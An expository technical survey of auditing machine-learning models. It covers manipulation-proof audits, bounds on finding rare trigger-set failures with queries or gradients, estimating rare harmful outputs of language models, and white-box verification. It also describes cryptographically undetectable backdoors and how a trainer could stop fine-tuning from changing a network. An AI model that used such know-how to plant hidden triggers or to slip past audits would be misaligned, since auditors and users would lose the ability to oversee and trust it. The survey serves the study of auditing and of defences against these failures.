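Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang introduced a framework for this problem in 2022. The company tells the auditor which class of models $\mathcal H$ it uses, such as linear classifiers, and then answers the auditor's queries truthfully using one model from that class. Afterwards it may switch to any other model in $\mathcal H$ that gives the same answers to those queries. An audit is manipulation-proof to within $\varepsilon$ if no permitted switch can change the measured property by $\varepsilon$ or more. Yan and Zhang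 studied demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive answer. The auditor must know which group each possible input belongs to.

The failure rate is a simpler property that shows the same effect. Suppose there are a million possible inputs and $\mathcal H$ contains every possible pattern of failures. After 738 random draws, the auditor has a good estimate of the queried model's failure rate. The company can then switch to a model that agrees on those 738 inputs and fails on all the others. To prevent the failure rate from changing by 0.05 or more, the auditor would have to query more than 950,000 inputs, whether at random or from a list. Random draws lose their advantage because the company chooses the new model after seeing them.

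A smaller class of models limits which ones the company can switch to. Suppose the auditor knows that the inputs lie in a certain order and that the model fails on exactly those beyond some cutoff. Binary search is deterministic and chooses each query based on the previous answers. With five queries, it narrows the cutoff to an interval containing about 3% of the inputs. Any model the company can switch to has its cutoff in the same interval, so switching can change the failure rate by at most about 3 percentage points. Random draws would need about 95 queries to narrow the interval to 5% of inputs with 95% confidence.

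*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) summarises the general bounds that Yan and Zhang proved for a finite class of models $\mathcal H$. The best deterministic audit needs $\mathrm{Cost}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ queries, a number defined recursively. It is zero if all the models in the class agree on the property to within $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it is one more than the $\mathrm{Cost}_\varepsilon$ of the class that remains after the best next query and the least helpful answer. Yan and Zhang proved that this number is hard to compute or even approximate. Their practical randomised algorithm needs at most about $\log|\mathcal H|\,\log|\mathcal X|$ times as many queries, where $\mathcal X$ is the set of inputs, but it has to train many models from the class.

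Simple random sampling needs on the order of $\log|\mathcal H|/\varepsilon^2$ queries. With that many draws, the sample gives a good estimate of every model's failure rate at once, so two models that agree on the sample must have nearly the same failure rate. For a class of a million models and a permitted change of 0.05 in failure rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 14,000 draws at 95% confidence. For the class of all networks with a billion 16-bit weights, it gives about 9 trillion. That figure is only an upper bound, but it shows how weak the guarantee becomes for large classes.

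Knowing the class $\mathcal H$ doesn't help the auditor if $\mathcal H$ can reproduce any labelling of the inputs. Godinot and colleagues prove that no audit strategy is then more manipulation-proof than random sampling with the same number of queries, because the answer on one input gives no information about the answer on another. They extend the result to classes that can reproduce any labelling with a limited rate of errors. Their theorem covers classifiers with two labels, two groups and finitely many inputs. Like Yan and Zhang, they assume that the company answers truthfully during the audit and never contradicts an earlier answer.

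The assumption about the class is realistic for large models, which can often fit very large training sets almost perfectly. Godinot and colleagues also tested common models for tabular data and measured how much a company could change demographic parity after a random audit. The company could change it more when the model had higher capacity, which they measured by how well the class can fit random labels. Yan and Zhang's experiments, in which choosing queries carefully did help, used linear models on small datasets.

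Against a high-capacity model, therefore, no other strategy prevents manipulation better than random sampling. An auditor with only black-box access can repeat the audit at unannounced times with a fresh random sample. Each round of 738 queries gives a new estimate that is valid for the model then in use, whatever its class. Godinot and colleagues hope that their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access. An auditor with access to the weights could compare those in use with those audited and notice if the company had replaced the model.

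## Rare failures that neither outputs nor gradients point to

A random sample of 738 inputs measures any model's failure rate to within 5 percentage points. That is too coarse to reveal a failure that occurs once in a thousand uses, because models with and without the failure would get nearly the same estimate. The evaluator has to see the failure at least once to detect it.

### Random tests against a trigger set

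Suppose a model behaves badly only on a trigger set, and a random test input falls in that set with probability $\varepsilon$. The probability that $m$ independent tests all miss it is
$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m},$$
which falls to $\eta$ once $m$ reaches about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$, so a trigger set ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger set and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. The first hit takes 1,000 tests on average, but there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 tests all miss.

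Measuring the failure rate takes many more tests than finding the first failure. After $m$ tests, the observed rate has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon m}$, so getting within 10% of a true rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ takes about 100,000 tests.

If all $m$ tests pass, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. A rate above $3/m$ would have produced at least one failure with probability at least 95%, since $\ln 20$ is about 3. After 3,000 passes, the evaluator can reject any rate above 0.001 at 95% confidence. The probability that this model is safe also depends on how common hidden triggers are among such models. If one model in ten has a trigger set of probability 0.0001 and the rest have none, 3,000 passes reduce the chance that this model has one from 10% to only 7.6%.

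The limit also leaves room for many failures when a model is widely used. A model that fails six times in a million has a 98% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, and that even a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average. The limit also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

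### Adaptive queries

An evaluator can also look for suspicious answers and test inputs similar to the ones that produced them. This doesn't help if the trigger set is placed at random and the model behaves normally everywhere else.

Let there be $N$ possible inputs, and pick $\varepsilon N$ of them at random as the trigger set, so that each input is a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$. Imagine first that the evaluator examines a safe model with no triggers. The evaluator's own random choices and the safe model's answers determine $m$ queries $x_1,\dots,x_m$, and none of them depends on the trigger set. Now swap in the unsafe model. Its answers are the same until a query hits a trigger, so the evaluator sends the same queries up to that point. The evaluator therefore hits the trigger set only if one of $x_1,\dots,x_m$ lies in it. Each does so with probability $\varepsilon$, and adding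 these up gives
$$\Pr[\text{hit}]\le m\varepsilon.$$

With 100 queries and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the best adaptive strategy has at most a 10% chance of a hit, and random testing has a 9.5% chance. The bound becomes loose as $m\varepsilon$ approaches 1, but choosing queries adaptively is no more useful there. When $N$ is large, any $m$ different queries hit with probability very close to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so a 95% chance still takes about 3,000 queries.

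By the averaging argument behind Yao's principle, every evaluator has some trigger set of this size that it hits with probability at most $m\varepsilon$, regardless of its computing power. An evaluator with a good hunch, such as that the triggers involve dates, may do better, because for that evaluator the placement isn't uniformly random.

### Gradients and hidden peaks

The proof used only one fact about the answers, that they are the same for both models until a query hits the trigger set. The same proof covers gradients under a slightly stronger condition. Suppose inputs are lists of numbers and the two models are identical in a small neighbourhood of every query outside the trigger set. Their values, gradients and higher derivatives then agree at the query, so even a local oracle gives the same answer for both. An evaluator with gradients therefore still hits the trigger set with probability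 at most $m\varepsilon$.

Requiring the model to be smooth does not rule this out. The function that equals $e^{-1/(1-r^2)}$ at distance $r<1$ from some point and zero everywhere else has derivatives of every order. Adding it to a model's score creates a peak around that point but leaves the score and all its derivatives unchanged outside the unit ball.

A limit on the slope helps because it forces peaks to be wide, which limits how many fit in the input space. The earlier bound for functions on the unit cube uses this fact, but it covers only deterministic algorithms. Placing the peak at random extends the bound to randomised algorithms. Dividing each axis into $k$ equal parts gives $k^d$ cells, and each has room for a peak of any height below $L/(2k)$, where $L$ is again the limit on the slope. If one randomly chosen cell contains a peak and the score is zero everywhere else, $m$ queries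 find the peak with probability at most $m/k^d$.

With 4 cells per axis and 20 dimensions, there are $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$, places to hide a peak of height nearly $L/8$. An evaluator needs 550 billion queries for an even chance of finding it, with or without gradients. At a thousand queries a second, that takes 17 years. If the peak can be half as high, there are about a million times as many places to hide it.

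### Estimating losses in deployment

In a preprint, Srivastava considers triggers that are rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average loss in deployment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Triggers have probability at most $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\rho$ in deployment, and they change the average loss by $\lambda$. The unsafe model's output matches a safe model's on every input outside the trigger set and differs on every input inside it.

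The first theorem covers passive evaluators, who draw $m$ tests from the testing distribution. Their expected error on at least one of the two models is at least
$$\frac{\rho\lambda}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$
With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test hits a trigger and the evaluator makes the same observations on both models. The true losses differ by at least $\rho\lambda$, so any estimate is wrong by at least $\rho\lambda/2$ for one of them. A slightly tighter calculation would replace the 4 in the bound with a 2. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, $m=1{,}000$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.8$, the bound is 0.09, a large error for an average loss.

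This theorem holds even if the evaluator knows exactly which inputs would be triggers, because a passive evaluator cannot choose to test them. The bound no longer applies if the evaluator can choose inputs, as when a tester who thinks of snow drives in snow.

The second theorem lets the evaluator query any input and uses a hash function to place the trigger set at random. The error is then at least
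$$\frac{\varepsilon\lambda}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$
The deployment probability $\rho$ does not appear in this bound because a randomly placed trigger set is on average as rare in deployment as in testing. This makes the bound very small, at most 0.00025 when $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$. With those values, an evaluator who made no queries and reported the safe model's loss would be off by only about 0.001 on average. The limit on the chance of finding a trigger is more informative than this limit on the error. The argument given above for the hit probability needs only that each input be a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, although Srivastava argues that the hash values of any $m$ inputs must also be independent of one another.

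Triggers can be rare in every test and common in deployment only if the deployment environment contains information about where they are. The third theorem provides this information through a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Each input is a pair $(x,\pi)$ of $n$-bit strings, and the model misbehaves when applying the function to $\pi$ gives $x$. A random pair meets this condition with probability $2^{-n}$. The deployment environment uses the key to compute a matching $\pi$ for every $x$, so all its inputs are triggers. Srivastava concludes that no evaluator with realistic computing power can use outputs to distinguish this model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

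The conclusion holds only if the evaluator cannot compute the function in the forward direction. Otherwise, as Srivastava acknowledges, the evaluator could pick any $\pi$, compute $x$ and submit the pair. Even with that condition, the proof has a gap. It covers reversing the function, computing it forwards and guessing uniformly, but not guessing pairs that are more likely to work. For example, the RSA trapdoor function maps 1 to itself under every key, so an evaluator who submits 1 as both halves of the pair finds a trigger immediately. A function whose outputs are unpredictable without the key would repair the theorem. The theorem covers only black-box access and does not address whether cryptography can hide a behaviour from someone who has the weights.

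### A white-box theorem that deployment data explains

Srivastava's fourth theorem is meant to show that white-box access overcomes these limits. The evaluator has a probe, a classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the input is a trigger. Let $\gamma$ be the probe's accuracy on triggers plus its accuracy on other inputs, minus 1. According to the theorem, an evaluator can estimate the deployment loss to within $\tau$, with failure probability at most $\eta$, from
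$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2\tau^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$
samples from deployment and as many from testing. For a probe with 90% accuracy on both kinds of input and $\tau=\eta=0.05$, that is about 62,000 samples from each.

However, an evaluator with deployment samples doesn't need a probe. They can run the model on those samples and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 samples are enough for the same guarantee, whereas the theorem would require 39,000 even with a perfect probe. The deployment data removes the difficulty, and Srivastava gives that data only to the white-box evaluator.

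The theorem also assumes that the evaluator has a probe and knows its accuracy. But measuring how often the probe catches triggers requires known triggers, which the evaluator lacks.

The estimator is also biased. Suppose that, with the same probe, a fifth of the inputs are triggers and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The true average loss is 0.20, but Srivastava's formulas for correcting the probe's mistakes converge to about 0.11 however many samples the evaluator collects, so the guarantee fails for $\tau=0.05$. The preprint corrects the trigger frequency properly but not the losses, so a probe could still help an evaluator who has deployment inputs but cannot judge the outputs, for example because the harm appears only months later.

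### Do trained models leave a slope?

All these lower bounds assume that the model behaves completely normally outside the trigger set. One objection is that training rarely produces such a model. The same weights handle every input, so a model that misbehaves on one phrase may also be slightly more likely to misbehave on similar phrases. A search could then follow these small increases towards the failure, and gradients would let it do so with fewer queries.

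There is some evidence that a model that consistently refuses a request can still have a small probability of complying. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat the safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An evaluator who can measure the probability of compliance can look for changes to the prompt that raise it.

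*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) provides more direct evidence, finding that gradient-guided searches of the input space beat random sampling on small language models. It also describes a case where gradients would not help, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash (a standard cryptographic scrambling) of its input. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random. Estimating how often something happens can thus be much easier than finding an example of it.

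Neither group studied models trained to hide a failure, so their results give little evidence about whether gradients point to deliberately planted triggers.

### Rare outputs on random inputs

Wu and Hilton estimated how often a given token is a model's top choice for the next token when the input is random text. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal digits or English words in random order. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method roughly 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, random sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a one-in-ten-million token even once.

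Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target token more common and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input a thousand times as likely, a hit on that input counts one thousandth as much. The first method uses gradients of the target token's score to make some input tokens more common, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, using gradients to propose changes to one token at a time, so it can exploit combinations of tokens.

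A third method estimates the probability of the target token without searching for an input that produces it. It runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and records the activations just before the output. It splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A fourth method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

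Wu and Hilton report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these into the factor by which a typical estimate is off. They treat the error of the best constant guess as the error of random sampling, which would nearly always return zero.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution | 11 | 12 | 12 |
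| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The searches that use gradients do best at every model size, so gradients help find inputs that produce many of these tokens. The method that treats each position separately gets worse as models grow, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. A typical error of a factor of 5 is still large, and it would have been larger without a calibration step in which Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator of a real model does not have those probabilities.

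Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that step. Both importance-sampling methods often found no input that produced the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, because the gradient was too weak to guide the search within its budget. The recombined activations gave nonzero estimates, but these were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

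Their own method searches over activations instead of inputs, and breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. For example, thirty events that each have probability one half, given the one before, have a joint probability of about one in a billion. The method starts with a population of typical activations and discards those that give the target token a low score relative to other tokens. It replaces them with modified copies of the remaining activations, and repeats this until the target token scores highest. Multiplying together the fractions kept in each round gives the estimated probability of the rare event.

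The best method depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are weighted. When they counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the recombined activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the recombined activations did better because they tend to overestimate, a bias a safety evaluator may well prefer. The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

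The trigger-set bound also applies to both activation methods, because they estimate from the activations that ordinary inputs produce. If an unsafe model with a trigger has the same activations as the safe model on every sampled input, and the same final layer, each method gives the same estimate for both models, apart from random variation. Parulekar and Liu add that the extreme activations their method reaches may not correspond to any real text, and that nobody has tested it on models with more than four layers.

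### Estimates without any samples

An evaluator who reads the weights is not subject to limits on queries. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. They start from the known distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes the mean and covariance of the activations. For more accuracy, they also track higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

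Their comparison is in computing time. For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time of order $n^2/\tau^2$ to reach a mean squared error of order $\tau^2$, and their best method takes $n/\tau^2$. The theorem requires polynomial activation functions and a $\tau$ of order $1/n$ or smaller. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

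These networks have random weights and normally distributed inputs, and the theorem averages the error over the choice of weights. A random network almost never contains a planted trigger, so a method can be accurate on average and still miss the trigger in a network that has one.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Language models usually sample their replies at random, so a failure can be rare even for a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a given prompt by importance sampling. They sample replies from an unsafe copy of the model, which they make by adding to its activations a vector that makes it less likely to refuse. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

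Suppose a harmful reply has probability 0.0001 under the original model and 0.1 under the copy. In 500 samples, the copy gives this reply about 50 times. Each instance counts for 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the average over all 500 samples is about 0.0001, the reply's probability under the original. With 500 samples from the original instead, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

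On real models, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But if the original model can give a harmful reply that the copy rarely gives, most runs will miss it and the estimate will be too low.

Importance sampling of this kind reduces the number of replies an evaluator must sample per prompt, but the evaluator still has to choose the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor predictor for another.

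### Forecasting from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts failures on untried prompts from the elicitation probabilities of test prompts. A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts tends to rise with $n$, and the paper forecasts how fast.

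The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then under fairly general conditions $-\ln p_n$ falls roughly as a power of $n$. Suppose $-\ln p_n$ is 20 for $n=100$ and 10 for $n=1{,}000$, so that $p_n$ is about two in a billion and 0.005%. Then $-\ln p_n$ should be 5 for $n=10{,}000$ and 2.5 for $n=100{,}000$, which makes $p_n$ about 0.7% and 8%. An evaluator who tested 1,000 prompts and saw no failures could therefore predict a serious risk at 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

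They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test prompts. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Accuracy improved with more test prompts, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

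Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled full replies and checked them for a key word. Its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts, and they forecast for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set contains. Their method also assumes that the worst prompts in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst prompts in the test. A trigger set violates this second assumption. Suppose one prompt in a million activates a separate mechanism that has no effect on other prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of including no triggers, and in that case the forecast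 is the same as it would be for a model without the mechanism.

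## What the weights give beyond gradients

If a separate mechanism makes a model misbehave on a trigger, the weights must contain that mechanism, even when the model's outputs and gradients on other inputs show no sign of it. An auditor who has the weights needs no queries, so a lower bound on queries does not directly limit what they can learn. They are limited by computing time and by how well they understand the weights.

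Suppose a network with one input computes a single hat, a bump that any finite number of queries can miss:
$$h(x)=\max(x-t,0)-2\max(x-t-1,0)+\max(x-t-2,0).$$
The function rises from 0 at $t$ to 1 at $t+1$ and falls back to 0 at $t+2$. An auditor with the weights can read $t$ from the biases. But an auditor who uses the weights only to run the network and compute gradients can still miss the hat, and the bounds on the number of queries then apply to the number of runs.

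### Reading, editing and training

With the weights, an auditor can record the activations on any input and look for signs of a behaviour that the output does not show. The auditor can also change the activations, for example by setting one unit to zero, to test whether that unit contributes to the behaviour. An auditor cannot answer these questions from outputs alone, and asking the model is a poor substitute. Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. They add that black-box access hides a system's components, so when a system refuses a harmful request, an outside evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it.

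Fine-tuning can bring out capabilities that a model has but does not normally show. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures built into large language models.

A model's response to fine-tuning is not a testable property, because networks that compute the same function can respond differently. The one-unit network $f(x)=w\max(ax,0)$ computes the same function with $a=w=1$ as with $a=2$ and $w=\tfrac12$, so no set of queries can distinguish the two versions. But one gradient step of size 0.1 to raise the output at $x=1$ increases the first network's output from 1 to $1.1\times1.1=1.21$ and the second's to $0.7\times2.05=1.435$.

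### Bounds over whole regions of inputs

The weights also let an auditor prove statements about infinitely many inputs at once. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time. If the network computes
$$f(x)=\max(x,0)-\max(x-0.5,0)$$
for $x$ between 0 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so $f$ lies between $-0.5$ and 1. An evaluator who can only query $f$ and knows nothing else about it cannot prove any bound.

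The true range is 0 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a wider one because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on $x$. The auditor can correct this by splitting the input interval at 0.5, where the second unit switches on. Below that point $f(x)=x$, and above it $f(x)=0.5$. In general, a ReLU network is linear once the auditor fixes which units are on, so linear programming can find the largest output in each case. But if the auditor cannot settle the state of $k$ units in advance, there may be $2^k$ cases, or about $10^{15}$ when $k=50$.

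Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. A network that encodes a logic puzzle illustrates the difficulty. Its inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ lie between 0 and 1. The puzzle has $m$ clauses, such as "$x_1=1$ or $x_2=0$ or $x_3=1$", and asks for zeros and ones that satisfy them all. This example clause gets the penalty
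$$\max\bigl(1-x_1-(1-x_2)-x_3,\;0\bigr),$$
which is 1 if the inputs are zeros and ones that break the clause, and 0 if they satisfy it. Each input also gets the penalty $\max(x_i,0)-\max(2x_i-1,0)$, which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The network's score is minus the sum of all the penalties.

The network has one hidden layer of $m+2n$ units and encodes an instance of 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. Some input scores 0 exactly when the instance has a solution. The auditor can read the instance from the weights, but finding the failure, an input that scores 0, is still as hard as solving it.

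NP-completeness is a worst-case result, and many networks are easier to verify. Practical verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute and split into cases only where those bounds are too loose. They also need a precise statement of the property to be verified. "No image within this distance gets a different label" is precise, but it is much harder to write a formula that defines which of a language model's replies are harmful.

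### When any version of the code reveals more than queries

A developer might scramble a program before giving it to the auditor. Ideally, the auditor could then efficiently compute nothing from the scrambled program that they couldn't also compute efficiently from queries. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) that no scrambling method achieves this for every program.

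A pair of programs shows that having a program's code can reveal more than querying it. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be random secret strings of $k$ bits each. Program $C$ returns $\beta$ on input $\alpha$ and zero on everything else, so its trigger set is one input. Program $D$ takes a program as input, runs it on $\alpha$ and returns 1 if the result is $\beta$. An evaluator who can only query the two programs has almost no chance of guessing either secret when $k$ is large, so they cannot tell $C$ from a program that always returns zero. An auditor who has any code that computes $C$, however scrambled, can give it to $D$ as input and get 1.

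The full theorem builds this idea into a single family of programs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A reader given any efficient program that computes the same function as a member of the family can reconstruct that member's source code, in time roughly quadratic in the given program's running time. An efficient algorithm limited to queries can predict any particular bit of that code barely better than by guessing.

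While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing inputs and outputs (quoted by Casper and colleagues). The programs $C$ and $D$ are a counterexample to any claim this general. But they are not evidence about ordinary networks, since $D$ exists only to recognise $C$, and Barak and colleagues call their own example somewhat contrived. The theorem also does not rule out a developer hiding particular facts in particular programs.

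### Searches that stay hard with the code

Sometimes having the code doesn't help the auditor in practice, even when a solution is guaranteed to exist and is easy to check. A graph is a set of points with an edge between some pairs. Ramsey's theorem implies that every graph with $2^{2n}$ points contains a group of $n$ points in which either every pair has an edge or no pair does. An algorithm that can only check whether two given points have an edge needs at least on the order of $2^{n/2}$ queries to find such a group, which is about $10^{15}$ for $n=100$.

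*White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems* (Komargodski, Naor and Yogev, 2017) proves that the search can stay infeasible even when the algorithm has a short program that computes the graph's edges. The proof assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist. Such functions shorten their input, so some inputs must share an output, but no efficient algorithm can find two that do.

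The proof starts from a small graph with $2^{n/2}$ points and no uniform group of size $n$. A suitable random choice nearly always produces such a graph. A hash function maps each point of the large graph to a point of the small one, and two points in the large graph are joined by an edge exactly when their images are. Suppose an algorithm reads the program that computes these edges and finds a uniform group of $n$ points in the large graph. If their images were all different, the images would form a uniform group of size $n$ in the small graph, which has none. Two of the points must therefore have the same hash. Any efficient search algorithm would then find collisions efficiently, which contradicts the assumption that collisions are hard to find.

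Komargodski and colleagues construct a problem that requires exponentially many queries but can be solved in polynomial time by anyone with a program for the function. Roughly, the task is to produce a short program that reproduces the function's answers at many points. No short program can do this for a random function, but an auditor who already has a short program for the function being audited can submit it. The full construction adds steps to ensure that a short solution always exists. It relies on no unproved assumption, so no general rule can convert query bounds into bounds for auditors with the weights.

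For some problems, a function with a short program also needs few queries. Suppose the program has $s$ bits and a solution consists of $k$ inputs. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. List all programs of at most $s$ bits.
2. For each input, take the most common answer among the listed programs. These answers define a new function.
3. Work out a solution for this new function and query the $k$ inputs in it.
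4. If the real answers match, stop, because the solution is also correct for the real function. Otherwise, remove every program that disagrees with the real answers, which eliminates at least half the list, and repeat.

The list halves at most about $s$ times, so about $sk$ queries are enough. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights and a solution of two inputs, that is about 32 billion queries. The computation is infeasible because the initial list has about $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ programs. For these problems, having the code therefore mostly saves computing time.

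The algorithm works only if every possible function has a solution, because the function made from the most common answers may not match any program on the list. Searching a model for failures does not meet this condition, because a safe model has none. Komargodski and colleagues give the example of a function that returns 1 at one hidden point and 0 elsewhere. Its program can be short, but finding the point takes exponentially many queries.

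An auditor with the code may be able to read off the hidden point, but a program can store that point in a form that is hard to reverse, as login systems do with passwords. The program applies a one-way function to each input and compares the result with a stored value. The auditor may then see that a hidden point exists but be unable to find it.

### Planted behaviour that resists inspection

A customer who pays another company to train a model may worry about this kind of concealment. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers from an untrusted trainer who keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor, and the altered inputs are its trigger set.

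Their first theorem applies to every training method and assumes that one-way functions exist. It shows that the trainer can plant a backdoor whose triggers cannot be found efficiently without the key. A trigger is an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. The result holds for algorithms that query both models, and even for those that read the backdoored model's weights. Seeing a few triggers does not make it feasible to find new ones. The theorem covers only the search for triggers. The construction does not try to hide the backdoor's mechanism in the weights, so an auditor who reads them might notice something suspicious.

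The second theorem covers auditors who have the weights and only want to know whether a backdoor is present. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the output layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimensions) are hard in the worst case, as much of modern cryptography assumes, the trainer can plant a backdoor such that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one with more than negligible advantage. This holds even if the auditor has the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer reports having used. The trainer runs the training method faithfully and tampers only with those random numbers.

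Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. Neither white-box result covers networks with all layers trained by gradient descent, which is how developers usually train them. The paper presents both results as a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

Where the second theorem applies, it also limits verification of robustness. A network is robust if small changes to an input never change its label. A fast verifier that certifies only robust networks must reject every backdoored network, because a small change to any input can flip the label that a backdoored network gives it. No fast algorithm can distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained ones, so the verifier must also reject nearly every honestly trained network, even if all of them are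 robust.

A trainer can also make ordinary fine-tuning useless. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, whatever the training objective. The one-unit networks above responded differently to the same training step, but a network converted this way would not respond at all, which an auditor who tried to fine-tune it would at least notice.

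### Removing behaviour without detecting it

Someone who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. Suppose the answers are $-1$ and 1, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation ten times the length of the trainer's alteration to the input. The altered and unaltered inputs then produce almost the same distribution of noisy inputs, so their average answers can differ by at most 0.08, whatever the model and however many dimensions the input has.

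This defence needs only a fixed number of queries per input and no access to the weights, but the user must know roughly how large the alteration can be. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plan for larger alterations, and stronger noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The accuracy guarantee also assumes that the correct answer rarely changes between nearby inputs.

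Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points to later work by Goldwasser and other colleagues (2025) on removing backdoors without detecting them. A simple case shows how this can work. Suppose inputs are strings of bits and the correct answer is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd). A backdoored model gives the wrong answer on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all strings. To evaluate an input $x$, the user draws a random string $r$, flips the bits of $x$ wherever $r$ has a one, and submits both the result and $r$ to the model. The correct answer for $x$ is 0 if the correct answers for these two strings match and 1 if they differ.

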